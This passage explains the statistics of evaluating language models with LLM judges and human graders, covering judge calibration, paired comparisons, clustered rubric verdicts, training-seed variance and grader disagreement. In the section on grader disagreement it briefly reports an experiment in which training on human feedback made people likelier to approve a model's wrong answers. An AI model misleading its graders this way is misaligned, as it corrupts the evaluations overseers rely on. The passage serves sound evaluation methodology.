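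Lyu and Thompson then calibrated each judge by fitting a rising curve from its scores to the workers' average ratings, and checked the result on tasks left out of the fitting. This cut the average bias to at most 0.003 points on the nine-point scale, but three problems remained.

The calibrated scores explained at most 8.5 per cent of the variance in workers' ratings of individual answers, so a team could not use them to decide which answers are good enough to send to a patient.

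Counting calibrated scores of 7 or more also misestimated the share of acceptable answers, by 10.7 points for the median judge. Suppose a judge cannot distinguish answers that workers rate 5 from answers they rate 8, and the two kinds are equally common. Its calibrated score for all of them is 6.5, so none passes, although workers accept half. Directly calibrating the probability of acceptance reduced the error to 0.1 points or less. But so did a constant that didn't use the judge's scores, so a correct average is no evidence that the judge is useful.

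The judges also saved hardly any human work, because combining their scores with a small human sample typically gave estimates no more precise than the human sample alone. With 8.5 per cent of the variance explained, a linear correction can reduce the standard error by at most $1 - \sqrt{1 - 0.085}$, or 4.3 per cent. Results could be better for narrow rubric criteria, on which judges and people agree more closely than on overall acceptability.

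### Comparing two models on the same prompts

A comparison is more precise when both models answer the same prompts. For each prompt, the team subtracts the base model's score from the tuned model's, then averages the differences. If the differences have standard deviation $s_d$ over $n$ prompts, the 95 per cent margin of error for the average is $1.96\, s_d/\sqrt{n}$. With 500 prompts, scores from 0 to 1 and a standard deviation of 0.4, the margin is ±0.035, or 3.5 percentage points.

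Pairing helps because a hard prompt lowers both models' scores, and subtracting one score from the other removes this shared effect. Suppose each model's scores have a standard deviation of 0.4 and correlate at 0.5 across prompts. The paired differences also have a standard deviation of 0.4. With a separate set of 500 prompts for each model, the margin would be ±5.0 points, and the team would need twice as many prompts per model to match the paired margin of ±3.5. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends reporting the paired difference, its standard error and the correlation between the scores.

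| Prompts | 95% margin (points) | True gain detected 80% of the time (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±7.8 | 11.2 |
| 500 | ±3.5 | 5.0 |
| 2,000 | ±1.8 | 2.5 |
| 5,000 | ±1.1 | 1.6 |

The last column is larger than the margin because a true gain equal to the margin would be statistically significant only about half the time.

These margins cover the choice of prompts and the randomness of the answers, but not the judge's bias. In the invented example, 500 prompts would show a gain of 5.0 ± 3.5 points, which looks significant although the true gain is zero. To correct the measured gain, people need to grade both models' answers to a random sample of the prompts. PPI++ then works as before, using the difference between the two models' scores instead of a single score.

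A judge usually saves less labelling when estimating the difference between two models than when estimating one model's pass rate. Two versions of a model succeed and fail on mostly the same prompts, so the judge has less difference to detect. On a set of web tasks with expert labels, Li calculated that an ideally weighted judge was equivalent to 64 per cent more labels for a single success rate but only 30 per cent more for a difference. With 80 labelled coding problems, using the judge made the interval for the difference 5 per cent narrower, equivalent to about 11 per cent more labels. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) found much larger savings for single models, but it used graded scores instead of pass-or-fail verdicts. Its reference labels cost about 16 times as much as the judge's scores and came from a stronger language model rather than from people.

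### Clustered criteria and repeated training

A test with 500 prompts and 11 criteria each produces 5,500 verdicts, but the verdicts on a single answer are correlated, since an answer that misunderstands the question may fail most of its criteria at once. By the earlier formula for correlated judges, a correlation of 0.2 means the 11 verdicts on an answer count as only 3.7 independent ones, so the margin is 1.7 times as wide as it would be if all the verdicts were independent.

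*evalci* (2026), a software library for such comparisons, cites cases in which standard errors adjusted for clustering were more than three times the naive ones. If the ratio were three here, the 5,500 verdicts would carry about as much information as 600 independent ones. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that typical published standard errors are 40 to 60 per cent too small, so the correct intervals would be 1.7 to 2.5 times as wide.

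To fix this, the team calculates one rubric score per prompt and treats the prompt as the unit, as in the ±3.5 points above. If several prompts come from one document or are paraphrases of each other, the whole group becomes the unit. Human verdicts cluster too, so 200 verdicts on 18 answers provide less information than 200 verdicts on 200 answers, though reading 18 answers takes much less time.

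Models also answer the same prompt differently each time, and *evalci* warns that two evaluations of the same model can differ by more than the published gap between two models. Averaging several answers per prompt reduces this noise. If the noise accounts for half the variance of the paired differences, averaging four answers per prompt from each model reduces the margin at 500 prompts from 3.5 to 2.8 points.

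None of this accounts for the randomness of training. Rerunning it with the same settings but a different random seed (the number that fixes the random choices) produces a different model. For instance, two of the medical runs with Rubric Dropout had the same settings and ended 3 points apart. An interval from one run therefore applies only to that run's model. This is enough for deciding whether to release the model, but it takes several runs to show that the training method works.

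Suppose three runs gain 2, 5 and 8 points. The average is 5 and the standard deviation is 3, so the standard error is $3/\sqrt{3} = 1.7$. With only three runs, the 95 per cent margin is 4.3 standard errors, or ±7.5 points, so the method may have no effect. Five runs with the same spread would give ±3.7. These margins leave out the error from the choice of test prompts, because all the runs use the same ones. Reporting only the best run would inflate the result, just as reporting only the best checkpoint does.

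### When human graders disagree

All these corrections treat the human verdict as the truth. Lee and colleagues explicitly assume that people agree or have a fixed procedure for settling disagreements. In practice, two experts agreed on 89.3 per cent of the web tasks Li used that had two labels, with a kappa of 0.78, and the legal and financial experts in PRBench agreed much less.

Some disagreement comes from carelessness. If each person gets a random 10 per cent of verdicts wrong, a true improvement from 50 to 60 per cent appears as 50 to 58, because the errors shrink every difference by a fifth. Errors that depend on which model is being graded do more harm, because they can produce a false gain. Li cites an experiment in which training a model on human feedback made people more likely to approve its wrong answers. Calibrating against these people's verdicts would preserve the false gain.

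Other disagreement is genuine, because physicians can reasonably differ on whether advice is clear enough for a worried parent. Such a criterion has no single true grade, so the gain depends on what the team chooses to estimate. Suppose 40 per cent of physicians would accept any given answer from the base model and 60 per cent any given answer from the tuned one. The average share of physicians who accept an answer rises by 20 percentage points. Under a majority vote of all physicians, the pass rate rises from 0 to 100 per cent. Under a majority vote of three-physician panels, it rises from 35 to 65 per cent. All three results are correct, so the team should choose which one to estimate before anyone grades.

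The team also needs at least two independent verdicts on some of the answers. Lyu and Thompson had only one rating for each answer, so they could not tell whether the judge or the worker was wrong when the two disagreed. With the rest of the budget, grading many answers once gives a more precise average than grading fewer answers several times.
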